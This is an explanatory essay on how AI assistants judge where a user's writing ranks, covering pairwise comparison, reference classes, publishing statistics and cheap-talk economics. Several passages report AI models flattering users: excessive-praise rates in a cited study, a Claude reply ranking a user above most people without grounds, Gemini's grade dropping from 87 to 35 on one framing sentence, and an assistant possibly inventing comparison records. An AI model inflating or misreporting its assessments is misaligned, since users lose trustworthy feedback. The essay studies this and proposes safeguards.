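Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had reached a more favourable verdict on comparisons made by the same model. They had GPT-4o-mini make 3 million comparisons among 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, and selected the top papers. These averaged 20.00 citations, slightly more than the 19.36 for the papers the conference accepted. Papers chosen by AI ratings averaged only 11.41, not far above the 8.56 for papers chosen at random.

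Huang and Zhou mainly measured success by whether AI judgments matched reviewers' scores, while Zhang and colleagues used citations. On 126 papers in their study with usable citation records, Huang and Zhou also found that comparisons tracked citations better than direct scores did (correlations of 0.308 versus 0.238). But comparisons happened to match the reviewers better on those papers too, so the sample may explain some of the difference.

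Ties probably matter more than where scores fall on the scale, which is how Huang and Zhou explain the usual advantage of comparison. Their explanation accounts for their own results, but generous scores do no harm when a conference accepts a fixed number of the top-scoring papers, whereas ties mean that some places have to be settled by something other than the score. Most of the ratings in Zhang and colleagues' study were 6 or 7. In Huang and Zhou's smaller set, 87 of the 232 papers shared the top score. About 61% of those 87 deserved acceptance, compared with 40% of all the papers, so the scores carried information but couldn't separate the best papers from the good ones.

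Zhang and colleagues also used far more judgments, with each paper taking part in about 840 comparisons, while the ratings rested on three AI reviews and a summary. Their results had started to level off by about 100,000 comparisons, or 28 per paper, so the millions that followed may not have mattered much. Nobody seems to have averaged a similar number of direct scores per paper and checked the averages against citations. Zhang and colleagues' judge also read the main text as well as the abstract, and their Bradley–Terry fit doesn't depend on the order of the results.

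Citations aren't a pure measure of quality, either. The papers the comparisons favoured had less novel topics, and 37.2% of those in the top tiers came from ten institutions, compared with 26.7% of the conference's own choices. A judge that favours well-known institutions and popular topics may predict citations well without judging quality well.

For a user with a single piece to place, direct scoring against a good set of references is the sensible first choice, provided the assistant averages several scores. Comparison is worth the extra work when too many references tie with the user's piece, or when the user has only a few references.

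### How far to trust a high percentile

Both routes give the piece's position in the judge's ordering, which may differ from its position among readers. If both orderings follow a normal curve and their correlation is r, a piece that the judge places z standard deviations above average will typically stand at r·z among readers. For the judge's 90th percentile, z is 1.28:

| Correlation between judge and readers | Typical standing among readers |
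|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85th percentile |
| 0.42 | 70th percentile |
| 0.2 | 60th percentile |

The last two rows use roughly the correlations that Huang and Zhou found for direct scores in the smaller and the full set. The full set is the better guide for an ordinary submission, because the smaller one had unusually many very good and very bad papers, which are easier to rank. At a correlation of 0.2, a paper at the judge's 90th percentile could be anywhere from about the 5th to the 99th percentile in the reviewers' ranking. These correlations come from an older, small model that read only abstracts, and a current assistant that reads the whole work may do much better. The reviewers' own scores are also noisy. Still, someone has to measure the correlation for a given kind of work before a user can treat the judge's 90th percentile as the readers' 90th percentile.

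If there is almost no correlation, as with the physics essays that Yeadon and colleagues had models mark, each piece would still get a precise-looking percentile, but the percentile would be meaningless.

### Percentiles that a model merely states

When an assistant that has read only one chapter replies "top 10% of first novels", it produces the number as it does the rest of its reply, by continuing the text. The number may draw on the many books and reviews in its training data, and it could be right, but the assistant did not calculate it from a sample of novels or a list of pairwise wins, and it has no standard error.

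Scoring the reference chapters themselves with this method would give percentiles that average 50, because each chapter is ranked against the others. Percentiles that an assistant states without computing them need not average 50.

No published study seems to have tested the percentiles that language models state about people's work. The nearest is *What Are the Odds?* (2024), which described a distribution to a model and asked for the percentile of a given number. This tests whether a model can use a supplied distribution. A model judging a first chapter would also need to know how good other first chapters are and how good this one is.

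Even with reference pieces in the prompt, the model still states a number rather than computing one. Huang and Zhou also tried showing GPT-4o-mini three similar papers with their human scores before it scored a new one. For the paper that all three reviewers had given a 1, the examples had scores of 5, 3 and 3. The model wrote that the paper might not reach the level of the best example, but gave it a 7. Across the 232 papers, this method inflated scores even more than plain scoring. Huang and Zhou mainly blame their reference papers, which clustered near the middle of the scale and included none above 8.

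An assistant that can run programs could carry out the whole procedure, given a suitable set of references. If it reports the 76th percentile, the novelist can ask which chapters it used, how hers did against each, and how wide the range is. An assistant that never made the comparisons could invent plausible answers, so she should ask for the record of individual verdicts or scores and repeat two or three of them in a new conversation.

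## With whose work should the user's work be compared?

"The 76th percentile of first novels" is an incomplete claim because it leaves out which first novels are meant. A careful judge could find the novelist's chapter better than three-quarters of the first novels that people begin, but worse than every first novel in a bookshop.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. To estimate the chance that John Smith will live another eleven years, one could count how many men of his age do. But he also has a job, an address and a medical history, and each puts him in another group with its own death rate. Venn pointed out that any person or event has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. If one class seems the natural choice, that is only out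 of habit.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule is sensible but often hard to apply. Suppose the novelist is writing a comic crime novel, and her chapter is at the 80th percentile of first crime novels and the 55th percentile of first comic novels. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower. The class of first comic crime novels is narrower than both, but she might find only twenty of them. If her chapter is really at the 70th percentile of all such novels, a random sample of twenty would typically give a percentile about 10 points too high or too low, compared with about 2 points for a sample of 400.

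Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the problem eases when someone makes many predictions at once. Two AI systems might estimate the chance that a literary agent will ask to read a whole manuscript, with one treating comic crime novels mainly as crime and the other mainly as comedy. For the same thousand manuscripts, the first gives an average chance of 30% and the second 10%. If agents ask for 120 of them, the first system's estimates are far too high for this group, and its developers can correct it. The novelist has only one manuscript, so she can't run this check, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a single case.

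The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem, and that a probability is always relative to some condition. It is easy to accept that percentiles are relative too, since a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Problems arise when an assistant gives a percentile without naming the population, or when the novelist wants to predict from a single number what will happen if she sends the book out.

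### Begun, finished, submitted and published

Imagine that 10,000 people begin a first novel. A thousand finish, 500 of those send the book to agents, and publishers accept 20, or 2% of the finished novels. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that only the best novels get through each stage, though this isn't true in practice.

| Rank among all 10,000 | Percentile of novels begun | Percentile of novels finished | Percentile of novels submitted | Percentile of novels published |
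|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 99.9th | 99th | 98th | 50th |
| 50th | 99.5th | 95th | 90th | Below all of them |
| 400th | 96th | 60th | 20th | Below all of them |

If publishers take the best s% of finished novels, a novel at percentile F of finished work has this standing among published ones:

published percentile = 100 × (F − (100 − s)) / s

If the best 2% of finished novels are published, a novel at the 99th percentile of finished novels is at the 50th percentile of published ones. A novel at the 95th percentile of finished novels is worse than every published one.

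An assistant could truthfully tell the writer of the novel ranked 400th that it is stronger than most first novels, since it is better than 60% of the finished ones. But four-fifths of the novels that agents receive are better than hers. If she takes the praise as a reason to submit, she is relying on a comparison with finished novels when she needs one with submitted novels.

Publishers don't choose purely on quality. In *The Debut Phenomenon*, McGrath (2026) describes how several agents turned down Chad Harbach's first novel, *The Art of Fielding*, before a 27-year-old agent sold it for $665,000 in an auction with eight bidders. She also explains that a first novel can be easier to sell than a third because publishers check how an author's earlier books sold, and a new author has no disappointing figures. Contacts may matter too. Jane Friedman looked at 131 deals for first novels from five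 months of 2024 and found that only about a fifth of the writers had no obvious connection to publishing, the media, entertainment or the literary world. Those connections might reflect years of practice as much as favours.

The weaker the link between quality and publication, the more published and unpublished novels overlap in quality. The table shows where two finished novels would stand among published ones if quality and publishers' preferences both followed normal curves and publishers took the 2% they liked best.

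| Correlation between quality and publishers' preferences | Novel at the 95th percentile of finished work | Novel at the 99th percentile of finished work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | Below all published novels | 50th percentile |
| 0.8 | 33rd percentile | 73rd percentile |
| 0.5 | 69th percentile | 90th percentile |

If publishers chose novels perfectly by quality, a novel that just missed being published would be worse than everything in print. If the correlation between quality and publishers' judgments were 0.5, the same novel would be better than two-thirds of what is in print. Nobody knows the true correlation, so a novelist who finds that her chapter is better than many published ones can't conclude that a publisher will want it.

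### What real acceptance rates show

Figures from National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), whose participants tried to write 50,000 words in November, give a rough idea of how many people who start a novel finish it. The Los Angeles Times' *NaNoWriMo results* (2013) reported 42,008 finishers among more than 310,000 starters, and *The History and Impact of NaNoWriMo* (Moran, 2023) gives 51,670 out of 413,295, both about one in eight. But 50,000 words may not be a complete novel, some participants had written novels before, and others may have finished in the spring.

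Literary agents reject nearly everything they receive. Faust (2016) reports in *Query Statistics* that in one July she received 250 queries, asked 23 writers for more material and made no offers. An agent at the Ki Agency heard from just over 500 authors in about a month. From the 300 or so reviewed so far, the agent had requested 23 full manuscripts and made two offers, with about half of the 23 still undecided. The cookbook agent Sally Ekus reports in *How many clients does a literary agent actually have?* that she receives more than 500 approaches a year and took on eight new clients in 2025. Some of her colleagues receive over 5,000 queries a year.

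These rates are for a single agent, and a novelist can query many. If each agent had a 0.7% chance of making an offer, the rate at the Ki Agency so far, and their decisions were independent, fifty queries would give her about a 30% chance of at least one offer. But agents often reject a manuscript for the same reasons, so the chance for a typical novel is probably lower.

Repeated queries also affect which novels are in an agent's inbox. A novel that finds an agent after five queries appears in five inboxes, while one that never finds an agent may appear in eighty. The novels in an agent's inbox are therefore probably weaker than the full set of submitted novels, so a chapter will rank at a higher percentile in the inbox than in the full set.

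One of the few public acceptance rates for publishers comes from HarperVoyager, a science fiction and fantasy imprint that accepted novels directly from writers for two weeks in October 2012. The Bookseller reported that the imprint signed 15 novels from more than 5,000 entries, or about 0.3%. Publishers Weekly listed 31 titles, most of which came from the same call, and counted more than 4,500 manuscripts. Even if the two lists don't overlap and every title came from the call, the acceptance rate would be about 1%.

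None of this gives the share of finished first novels that publishers take, because there is no reliable count of finished first novels. In *10 Insights I Learned from Analyzing the 2024 Women’s Fiction Debut Deals*, Garbo counted 403 deals for first works of fiction in Publishers Marketplace, a trade listing that doesn't include every deal. USA Today's *Can anyone get a book deal?* (2026) reports a little over 2,000 fiction deals of all kinds there in 2025. If only half of the 42,008 people who finished NaNoWriMo in 2013 were writing a first novel, 403 deals would cover fewer than 2% of them, even before counting people who wrote one some other way. The years don't match, and many of those drafts probably never went to an agent, but the assumed 2% still doesn't look too harsh.

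All of these figures concern traditional publishing, where someone has to choose the book. The Week's *When bots write books* reports that more than 4 million books of all kinds came out in the United States in 2025, 3.5 million of them self-published. If "published first novels" includes self-published ones, the comparison group is many times larger, and nobody selected most of the books in it for publication except their own authors.

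### The drafts that models rarely see

When an assistant reads one chapter and calls it "stronger than most first novels", any knowledge it has of first novels comes mainly from its training data. That data probably includes a great many published novels, since these are plentiful online and in digitised books, along with reviews and discussions of them. Most of the first novels people begin are drafts that usually stay on their writers' laptops, so very few of them are likely to be included. This is an inference from where such texts are kept, not a measurement of any model's training data. Amateur writers also post stories and unfinished serials on public sites, so the training data probably contains a good deal of unpublished fiction, though not a random sample of it.

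If the inference is right, "most first novels" could refer to a population about which the model has little information. If the assistant compares the chapter with published first novels, and those are the best 2%, a novel at the 97th percentile of finished work would seem worse than all of them, and the assistant would be expected to be discouraging. Assistants are often encouraging, which suggests that their praise may not come from such a comparison. An assistant might also adjust for most drafts being worse than published books, but without data on those drafts, the size of the adjustment would be a guess.

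Researchers could test this with a set of submissions like HarperVoyager's. They would have readers rank a random sample of the entries, then ask an assistant for each chapter's percentile among submitted novels and among published ones. An assistant that distinguishes between the two groups should give the same chapter a much higher percentile among the submissions.

### A population that someone actually collected

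Schools that use No More Marking, which builds writing scales from comparisons, avoid much of this guesswork because pupils of the same age all do the same writing task. In the secondary assessments, they write a persuasive essay under standardised conditions. According to No More Marking, each essay goes through up to 18 comparisons by AI and two by teachers. A statistical method called equating puts all the schools on one scale, and pupils receive a national grade. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* says the organisation also links its assessments, so a school can compare scores from different years.

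One round covered about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 14) at 177 secondary schools in the UK. Teachers made 133,983 decisions about which of two pieces was better, and No More Marking found that the AI agreed with 83% of them. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* describes an earlier trial with 5,251 pupils, in which the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 decisions. Teachers had agreed with one another 87% of the time in the previous comparable assessment. No More Marking calls 83% similar to the usual agreement between teachers, but its figures for teachers are a little higher, at about 85% to 87%.

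The disagreements were mostly about pieces of similar quality. On a scale from about 300 to 700, half of the 22,913 disagreements in the larger round involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and 90% involved gaps of 45 points or less. Only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points. When No More Marking examined the largest disagreements, it concluded that the teachers had been wrong, often because untidy handwriting had put them off. The organisation was checking its own product, but the trial also included a less subjective test. Teachers had judged writing by 2,297 of the same pupils the previous September, and those scores correlated at 0.65 with the new ones. The correlation between two earlier rounds judged only by people was 0.58. The AI therefore seems to measure much the same thing as teachers do.

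Transcription can introduce errors before the judging starts. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that the AI sometimes improves a pupil's writing while transcribing it, by making sense of a nonsensical passage. The pupil's percentile will then be too high even if the judges compare accurately, though the organisation has a system for catching such errors.

The population has limits too. Schools choose whether to take part, so the pupils aren't a random sample of the country. If the schools that join tend to have stronger writers, a pupil who is average for the country will look below average. Schools can also use the same AI judges for their own tasks, but those results aren't nationally standardised, so a pupil can learn where she stands in her school but not in the country.

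No one seems to have built anything similar for first novels. Publishers and agents hold large collections of submissions, but the writers sent them in only for consideration and would probably have to give permission for their use as reference pieces.

### Norms that go out of date

A percentile also depends on when the comparison group was measured. In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that elementary-school pupils in all fifty American states were scoring above the national average on published test results. This was possible because the "national average" came from groups of pupils who had taken the tests years earlier. If scores rise by 0.05 standard deviations a year, then after five years an average pupil is at the 60th percentile of the old group, and a state slightly below the current average can still be above the old one. Scores were also high because many schools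 had used the same test for years and could prepare their pupils for it.

Old norms are too generous if scores have since risen and too harsh if they have fallen. It's hard to say which way scores for novels are moving, because AI has changed both how many books people produce and how those books read. The Week cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found AI-generated text in about half of the books published in 2025 and sold on Amazon, up from 23% in 2023. It also reports that the number of new books in the United States rose by a third in 2025.

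The effect on a writer's percentile depends on how her work compares with the added work. Suppose the novelist's chapter is at the 76th percentile, and then an equal number of AI-assisted novels join the population. If her chapter ranks above 90% of them, her new percentile is the average of 76 and 90, which is 83. If it ranks above only 30%, her percentile falls to 53. LLM judges tend to favour AI prose, so an assistant might put her near the 53rd percentile, while a literary editor reading the same books might put her near the 83rd.

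Whoever assembles the reference population also has to decide whether to include AI-assisted novels. Excluding them may suit a novelist who hopes for a traditional publisher, since publishers have withdrawn books that they suspected AI had written, but publishers can't easily tell which books those are. Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos* describes how a debut author's agents abandoned a multimillion-dollar deal because they couldn't verify that he had written the whole novel himself. He denies the accusations. If even the agents who sold a book can't be sure, the person assembling the population can't simply remove the AI-written ones. Using only novels from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 would exclude nearly all of them, but the norm would then be several years old and wouldn't describe the novels that the user's is competing with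 now.

### Whose taste decides the order

Choosing which works to compare against doesn't settle who should rank them. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) studied how much readers differ. They combined five sets of ratings, in which 101 readers had judged 1,471 short stories and synopses by people and by AI. The readers included business students, online workers, literature students and professional critics. The researchers used a program to measure 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of emotion. They then trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader would prefer, and recorded which features each model relied on most.

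The readers fell into two groups. Most of the non-experts cared most about readability and rich language, while most of the experts cared most about how themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how feeling moved through the story. Marco and colleagues think this explains why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find the opposite.

Their basic idea is that a reader adds up a text's features, giving each a weight:

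U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Suppose the novelist's chapter scores 8 for readability and 4 for its handling of theme, and a rival chapter scores 5 and 7. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.7 and theme 0.3 would rate hers 6.8 and the rival's 5.6. If the weights are swapped, hers falls to 5.2 and the rival's rises to 6.4. In a ranking of many chapters, such differences in weighting could put the same chapter at the 80th percentile for the general public and the 40th for critics.

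The study has two weaknesses as evidence about real tastes. Experts and non-experts mostly read different texts and answered different questions, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the texts and questions. The method also measures how much a feature helped predict a reader's choices, not whether the reader preferred more or less of it, so sentence length could matter equally to two readers when one prefers long sentences and the other short ones.

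Professional readers disagree as well. At TBR, a writers' conference, novelists listed the agents they hoped to meet, and then every agent who worked in their genre rated their manuscripts. According to Publishers Weekly, two in three of the agents who gave a manuscript 4 or 5 out of 5 weren't on the writer's list. The organisers haven't said how many writers took part. The Ki Agency agent also described turning down books they were convinced would "sell quickly and do well". An agent's refusal may therefore be weak evidence of where a manuscript ranks, even in that agent's own opinion.

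A complete percentile includes both the population of works and the population of judges, as in "better than 76% of the first novels submitted to agents in 2026, in the judgment of literary agents". An LLM judge's ranking supports the phrase "in the judgment of literary agents" only if it closely matches the agents' own ranking.

### Peers, competitors or earlier drafts

The best comparison group depends on what the user wants to do with the answer. A 14-year-old who wants to know whether her writing is developing normally should compare it with work by other 14-year-olds. No More Marking's scale suits this because it groups pupils by school year. She would learn almost nothing from that comparison about whether a publisher would want her novel, since writing at the 95th percentile for Year 9 could be much worse than the weakest published book.

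For a decision about submitting, the relevant population is the manuscripts in the same genre that agents will receive at around the same time. A rank among these is useful only with a cutoff. In the imagined group of 10,000 novelists, publishers take 20 of the 500 submitted novels, so a book has to be at about the 96th percentile of submissions. A writer at the 80th percentile has done well but is still far from a deal. She shouldn't aim at the median published novel either, because it is the tenth best of the 20 and she only has to be among the 20. The most useful reference pieces are those near the cutoff, including some that publishers narrowly accepted and some they narrowly refused.

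Comparing the user's work with her own earlier drafts doesn't require other people's writing. It shows only whether she is improving, and it suits someone who writes for pleasure or is learning. She can improve and still be far from her goal. If she moves from the 30th to the 50th percentile of the 500 submitted novels, she has overtaken 100 of them, but she would need to overtake another 230 to reach the 96th.

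The same chapter can rank very differently in these populations, so an assistant could flatter the user by choosing a favorable one. An assistant that doesn't know the user's goal can ask about it before making any comparison. Knowing the goal makes Reichenbach's rule easier to apply, because only some of the chapter's properties matter. For example, an agent who handles crime fiction will compare the chapter with other crime novels, whatever the writer's age or home town.

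Often the right population exists but the user can't get a sample of it. The novelist can't read an agent's inbox, but she can usually read the opening pages of published novels free online. She could pick 20 at random from a list of one recent year's first novels in her genre, and have readers or an assistant compare each opening with hers. If hers is judged better in six of the comparisons, her best estimate is the 30th percentile of published first novels, with a 95% range from about the 12th to the 54th. If the judgments are sound, this is much better news than "stronger than most first novels", even though it sounds more modest. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to her, because editors have already worked on the published chapters but not on hers.

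## Can comparative praise be inflated too?

An AI assistant can tell a novelist that one of her stories is wonderful without lowering its assessment of her other work. If she asks it to rank three stories, it has to put one of them last. Economists have worked out when this kind of tradeoff makes a biased adviser believable. Their results suggest that some comparisons are hard to inflate and that others, including "stronger than most first novels", are very easy to inflate.

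### When praise for one student costs another

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener can't check. In *Comparative cheap talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) give the example of a professor who recommends students to an employer. Each student's quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The professor knows the true values and wants all the students hired. The employer knows only that the average is 0.5, and hires a student whose expected quality is above 0.6.

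Suppose the professor has one student and calls him excellent. If that were enough to get him the job, she would say it about every student, good or bad, so the employer learns nothing from it. The employer's estimate of the student stays at 0.5, and he doesn't get the job.

A recommender with two students can tell the employer which is better. The better of the two has an expected quality of 2/3 and the worse 1/3, so the employer hires the better one and turns the other down. She can't rank one student higher without ranking the other lower, and she has no reason to reverse the order because she gains more from placing the better student. The employer can therefore believe the ranking, even though praise for a single student was uninformative.

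The argument needs two conditions:

- The professor and the employer must both gain at least as much from a favourable decision about a better student as from one about a worse student.
- The students must look alike before she speaks. The employer expects the same of each, and she cares equally about each.

Small departures from the second condition do little harm to the ranking, but strong favouritism can undermine it. If everyone knows that the professor favours one student, the employer has reason to doubt her when she puts him first, though she can still rank the others credibly.

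Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a version of this on 80 business students. A "consultant" knew which of two projects was better and recommended one to a "client", who could also reject both for an alternative. When the consultant earned the same for either project, clients accepted 79% of recommendations, compared with the 50% that theory predicts for clients who hear nothing. When one project paid the consultant twice as much and clients knew it, they accepted 45% of the recommendations for that project and 77% of those for the other.

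### Ranking a user's own stories

An AI assistant earns no commission, and nobody has shown that it weighs the consequences of a ranking as the professor does. But it tends to flatter, so the user has the same reason for doubt. The claims about assistants that follow are inferences from the theory, not findings.

A novelist's three stories come close to meeting the conditions. All three are hers, so an assistant inclined to please her has no obvious reason to favour one, and it can't put them all first. The same holds for the strengths within one story. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) extends the argument to several features of a single product, such as a camera's quality and its ease of use. If the assistant tells the novelist that her dialogue is better than her plotting, it has to rate the plotting lower to praise the dialogue. A list of five strengths involves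 no such trade-off, but she could make it more informative by asking which of the five is weakest.

A user who asks an assistant to compare pieces of her work would do well not to mention her favourite. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, when one project was worth more to clients if it turned out to be the good one, consultants recommended it more often, even when the other was better.

As with Thurstone's scale, even an honest ranking leaves out whether all three stories are weak.

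A ranking can also be inflated without containing a false statement. Suppose the professor has three students. A full ranking gives them expected qualities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and only the top student gets a job. If she names the best two without separating them, each has an expected quality of 5/8, just above the employer's threshold of 0.6, and both get jobs. With a very large class, she could put up to 80% of the students in the top group before its average fell to the threshold, although only 40% of the class is individually good enough. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this may explain grade inflation at elite universities.

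An assistant could inflate comparative praise by telling a novelist with ten stories that eight of them are "among your strongest". The statement would be true, but she would learn only which two are weaker. Asking the assistant to rank all ten, with no ties, prevents this.

### The authors who lose nothing

An assistant can inflate a comparison such as "stronger than most first novels" because the other novelists aren't in the conversation to object, and they lose nothing by being ranked lower. In the terms of the theory, the user is the assistant's strong favourite.

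A formula in *Comparative cheap talk* shows how quickly this drains a comparison of information. Suppose an expert cares about raising the listener's opinion of two items, with a weight of 1 on the first and a smaller weight, λ, on the second. The listener knows the weights and discounts accordingly. In one simple version of the model, a verdict for the first item raises the listener's estimate of its quality from 0.5 to

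0.5 + β/6, where β = √(3 + 1/λ²) − 1/λ

With equal weights, λ and β are both 1 and the estimate rises to 0.67, as it did for the better of the two students. If the expert cares ten times as much about the first item, λ is 0.1 and the estimate rises only to about 0.525. The rise approaches zero as λ does, and "yours is better" then means little more than "the other one is below average".

This result implies that a favourable comparison with people the assistant has no reason to please should barely change the novelist's opinion of her chapter. That assumes she knows how strongly the assistant is biased in her favour, and she probably doesn't. In another part of the experiment, half the consultants earned double for one project, and clients couldn't tell which half. The biased consultants recommended that project 56% of the time when the other was better, compared with 41% when clients knew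 about the bias. Clients still accepted 52% of the recommendations for it, though some of these came from unbiased consultants.

The assistant can also choose a flattering population, and chance alone makes one easy to find. Suppose a chapter is exactly average in five populations, and the assistant compares it with a separate random sample of 20 works from each. In the most favourable sample, the chapter will typically rank at about the 63rd percentile. If the assistant reports only that result, it misleads the user even though it carried out the comparison correctly.

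### How often models praise too much

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured excessive praise directly. They started from the observation that the same words can be fair to one person and flattery to another. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but not an engineer. They therefore defined how much praise a reply warrants by how far the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user:

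warranted praise = a · S(b + c(V − E))

V is the quality of the contribution and E is the user's expected ability, both from 0 to 1. S is an S-shaped curve that limits how large warranted praise can get. The researchers fitted the constants a, b and c to their own judgments of sample replies. Excess praise is whatever the model gives beyond the warranted amount, or zero if it gives less.

Across 13,200 test cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 12.0% of replies, GPT-5.4 in 15.1%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rates were much higher on questions of moral reasoning, at 41.9% for Claude, 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. On economics and chemistry questions, which have right answers, Claude's rates were 1.3% and 0.3%. Feedback on a novel is more like the moral questions, although the study included no fiction.

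One of the excessive replies was a comparison. A user presented as a therapist defended a moral position by saying that "being there seems better than walking away". Claude called this a strong, nuanced answer that "most people would not arrive at naturally". That ranks the user above most people, but nothing in the exchange shows how most people would have answered, and the answer was shallow. In all four models, excess praise most often credited the user with insight, originality or depth, as it did here, and much less often with having completed the task.

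The amount of praise also depended only weakly on what people had done. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's cases into tenths by how much praise they warranted. The top tenth warranted about 200 times as much praise as the bottom tenth but received only about four times as much. Adding "What do you think?" to the same contribution raised Qwen's rate of excess praise from 20.4% to 37.7% and Claude's from 10.0% to 13.9%. Users who want feedback on their work nearly always ask a similar question.

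Whether praise is excessive is a matter of judgment. Two American schoolteachers with long experience, working from only a short definition of praise, agreed moderately with each other (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less with the researchers (0.45). The study also doesn't report comparative praise separately, so it doesn't show whether "better than most" is more or less inflated than "excellent".

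The measure would also miss some false comparisons. It allows for expected ability, so a beginner who exceeds expectations deserves warm praise even for a chapter at the 30th percentile of first novels. An assistant could then fairly say "This is a real step forward for you", but it would still be untrue to call the chapter "stronger than most first novels".

### From 87 to 35

A novelist who writes online informally tested how much a comparative grade can change while the text stays the same. *When Evaluating Literary Fiction, Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"* describes a scale for grading fiction against other writing: 0 is the slush pile (the unsolicited manuscripts a publisher receives), 20 the best fan fiction, 40 commercial fiction, 60 literary fiction, 80 an award winner and 100 the canon. He gave Gemini 3 his entire 450,000-word novel, presented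 it as someone else's manuscript, and asked for a grade. Gemini gave it 87, between an award winner and the canon.

He then added a sentence saying that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times. The grade fell to 35, below commercial fiction. In both cases Gemini defended its grade articulately and pointed to real weaknesses in the book.

This is one writer's test of one novel, and he reports a single grade for each prompt, so some of the 52-point drop may be ordinary variation between runs. Some drop might also be reasonable, since 14 rejections are evidence about an author, though weak. But the model had the entire book in front of it, so a sentence about other books should have counted for little. He suggests three possible causes: information early in a prompt may affect how the model reads everything after it, the model may have absorbed the publishing world's prejudices,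 or it may have read the sentence as a request for reasons to reject. If the last is right, the model was flattering the supposed publisher. The grade fell even though the scale was marked with kinds of books instead of numbers alone.

### Does it matter who the author is said to be?

Controlled experiments have found smaller effects, and they don't all agree. *Same Text, Different Filename* is the closest to current assistants. Three 2026 models scored four texts by the same person 152 times under each of six filenames, some of which named a person or an AI model as the source. On a ten-point scale, the average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but for a single document they reached 0.85. The effects also changed direction, so a novelist couldn't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. Gemini 4 Argon scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher when it was labelled "from Chen"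 than "from Sergey", but scored a book extract 0.35 points lower.

Authorship labels also swayed models that compared two texts directly. Haverals had models choose between a passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4. Without labels, the models had almost no preference, choosing GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time. The effect of the labels was about as large when they said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

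Most other experiments concern scientific papers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that an AI reviewer's rate of recommending rejection fell by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate, when it was shown who wrote the paper. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) varied authors' affiliation, gender, seniority and publication history, and found a strong bias based on affiliation. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) attached invented CVs or famous names to abstracts and found that the scores shifted systematically.

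But *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no such effect in two models. One gave papers an average score of 7.43 with the authors hidden, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with obscure ones. The effect of an author's reputation therefore seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

None of these experiments varied whether the work appeared to be the user's own, which is what matters most to the novelist. Two sources come close. *Syco-bench*, a set of tests for flattery on which models differ substantially, includes one that measures how much more a model favours an idea when it comes from the user than from someone else. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with a wrong opinion much more often when the prompt began "I believe" than when it began "They believe". Both concern ideas and opinions, and the results could be different for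 a chapter. No controlled study seems to have asked an assistant how the same story compares with other fiction, presenting it once as the user's own and once as a stranger's.

### Three safeguards

**Hidden authorship** is the easiest safeguard for a user to apply. The novelist can put her chapter among several others, remove all the names, and ask for a complete ranking without saying that any of them is hers. The assistant then has no favourite, the same condition that made the professor's ranking believable, so the other authors' chapters can beat hers. It can't favour her chapter because she wrote it, though it could still do so for another bad reason, such as its length.

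This works less well with a single chapter, because an assistant may assume that people wrote the chapters they paste in. Saying that a stranger wrote it might help, if the finding about "I believe" and "They believe" applies here too. Saying that she has already rejected the stranger's other work would probably replace one bias with another. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may also recognise the chapter. If the assistant doesn't know whose work it is reading, it can't fit its advice to her aims, so she could ask for the ranking first and for advice in a separate conversation.

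**A population fixed in advance** stops the assistant from choosing a flattering one after reading the chapter. The novelist could ask for a comparison with "first crime novels published in 2025" before pasting anything in. She also has to keep to that choice, because trying five populations and remembering the best result would mislead her just as much. Even with a fixed population, the assistant can still be generous and tell everyone that they beat most of those crime novels.

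**A record of how often the assistant gives each verdict** would expose that. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, when a stock analyst's "buy" rating works as a comparison, investors can believe it only because other shares carry a "sell". A record would show whether anyone ever gets the equivalent of "sell". Suppose an assistant judges a random sample from the population it names and gives a verdict to a share s of the sample, when the verdict can be true of only a share t of the population. If s is larger than t, then, apart from sampling error, the share of those verdicts that must be false is at least

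(s − t) / s

If an assistant tells 90% of the users in a sample that their work is "better than most", at least 44% of those compliments are false, because the claim can be true of at most half the sample. If it tells 30% that their work is in the top 10%, at least two-thirds of those compliments are false.

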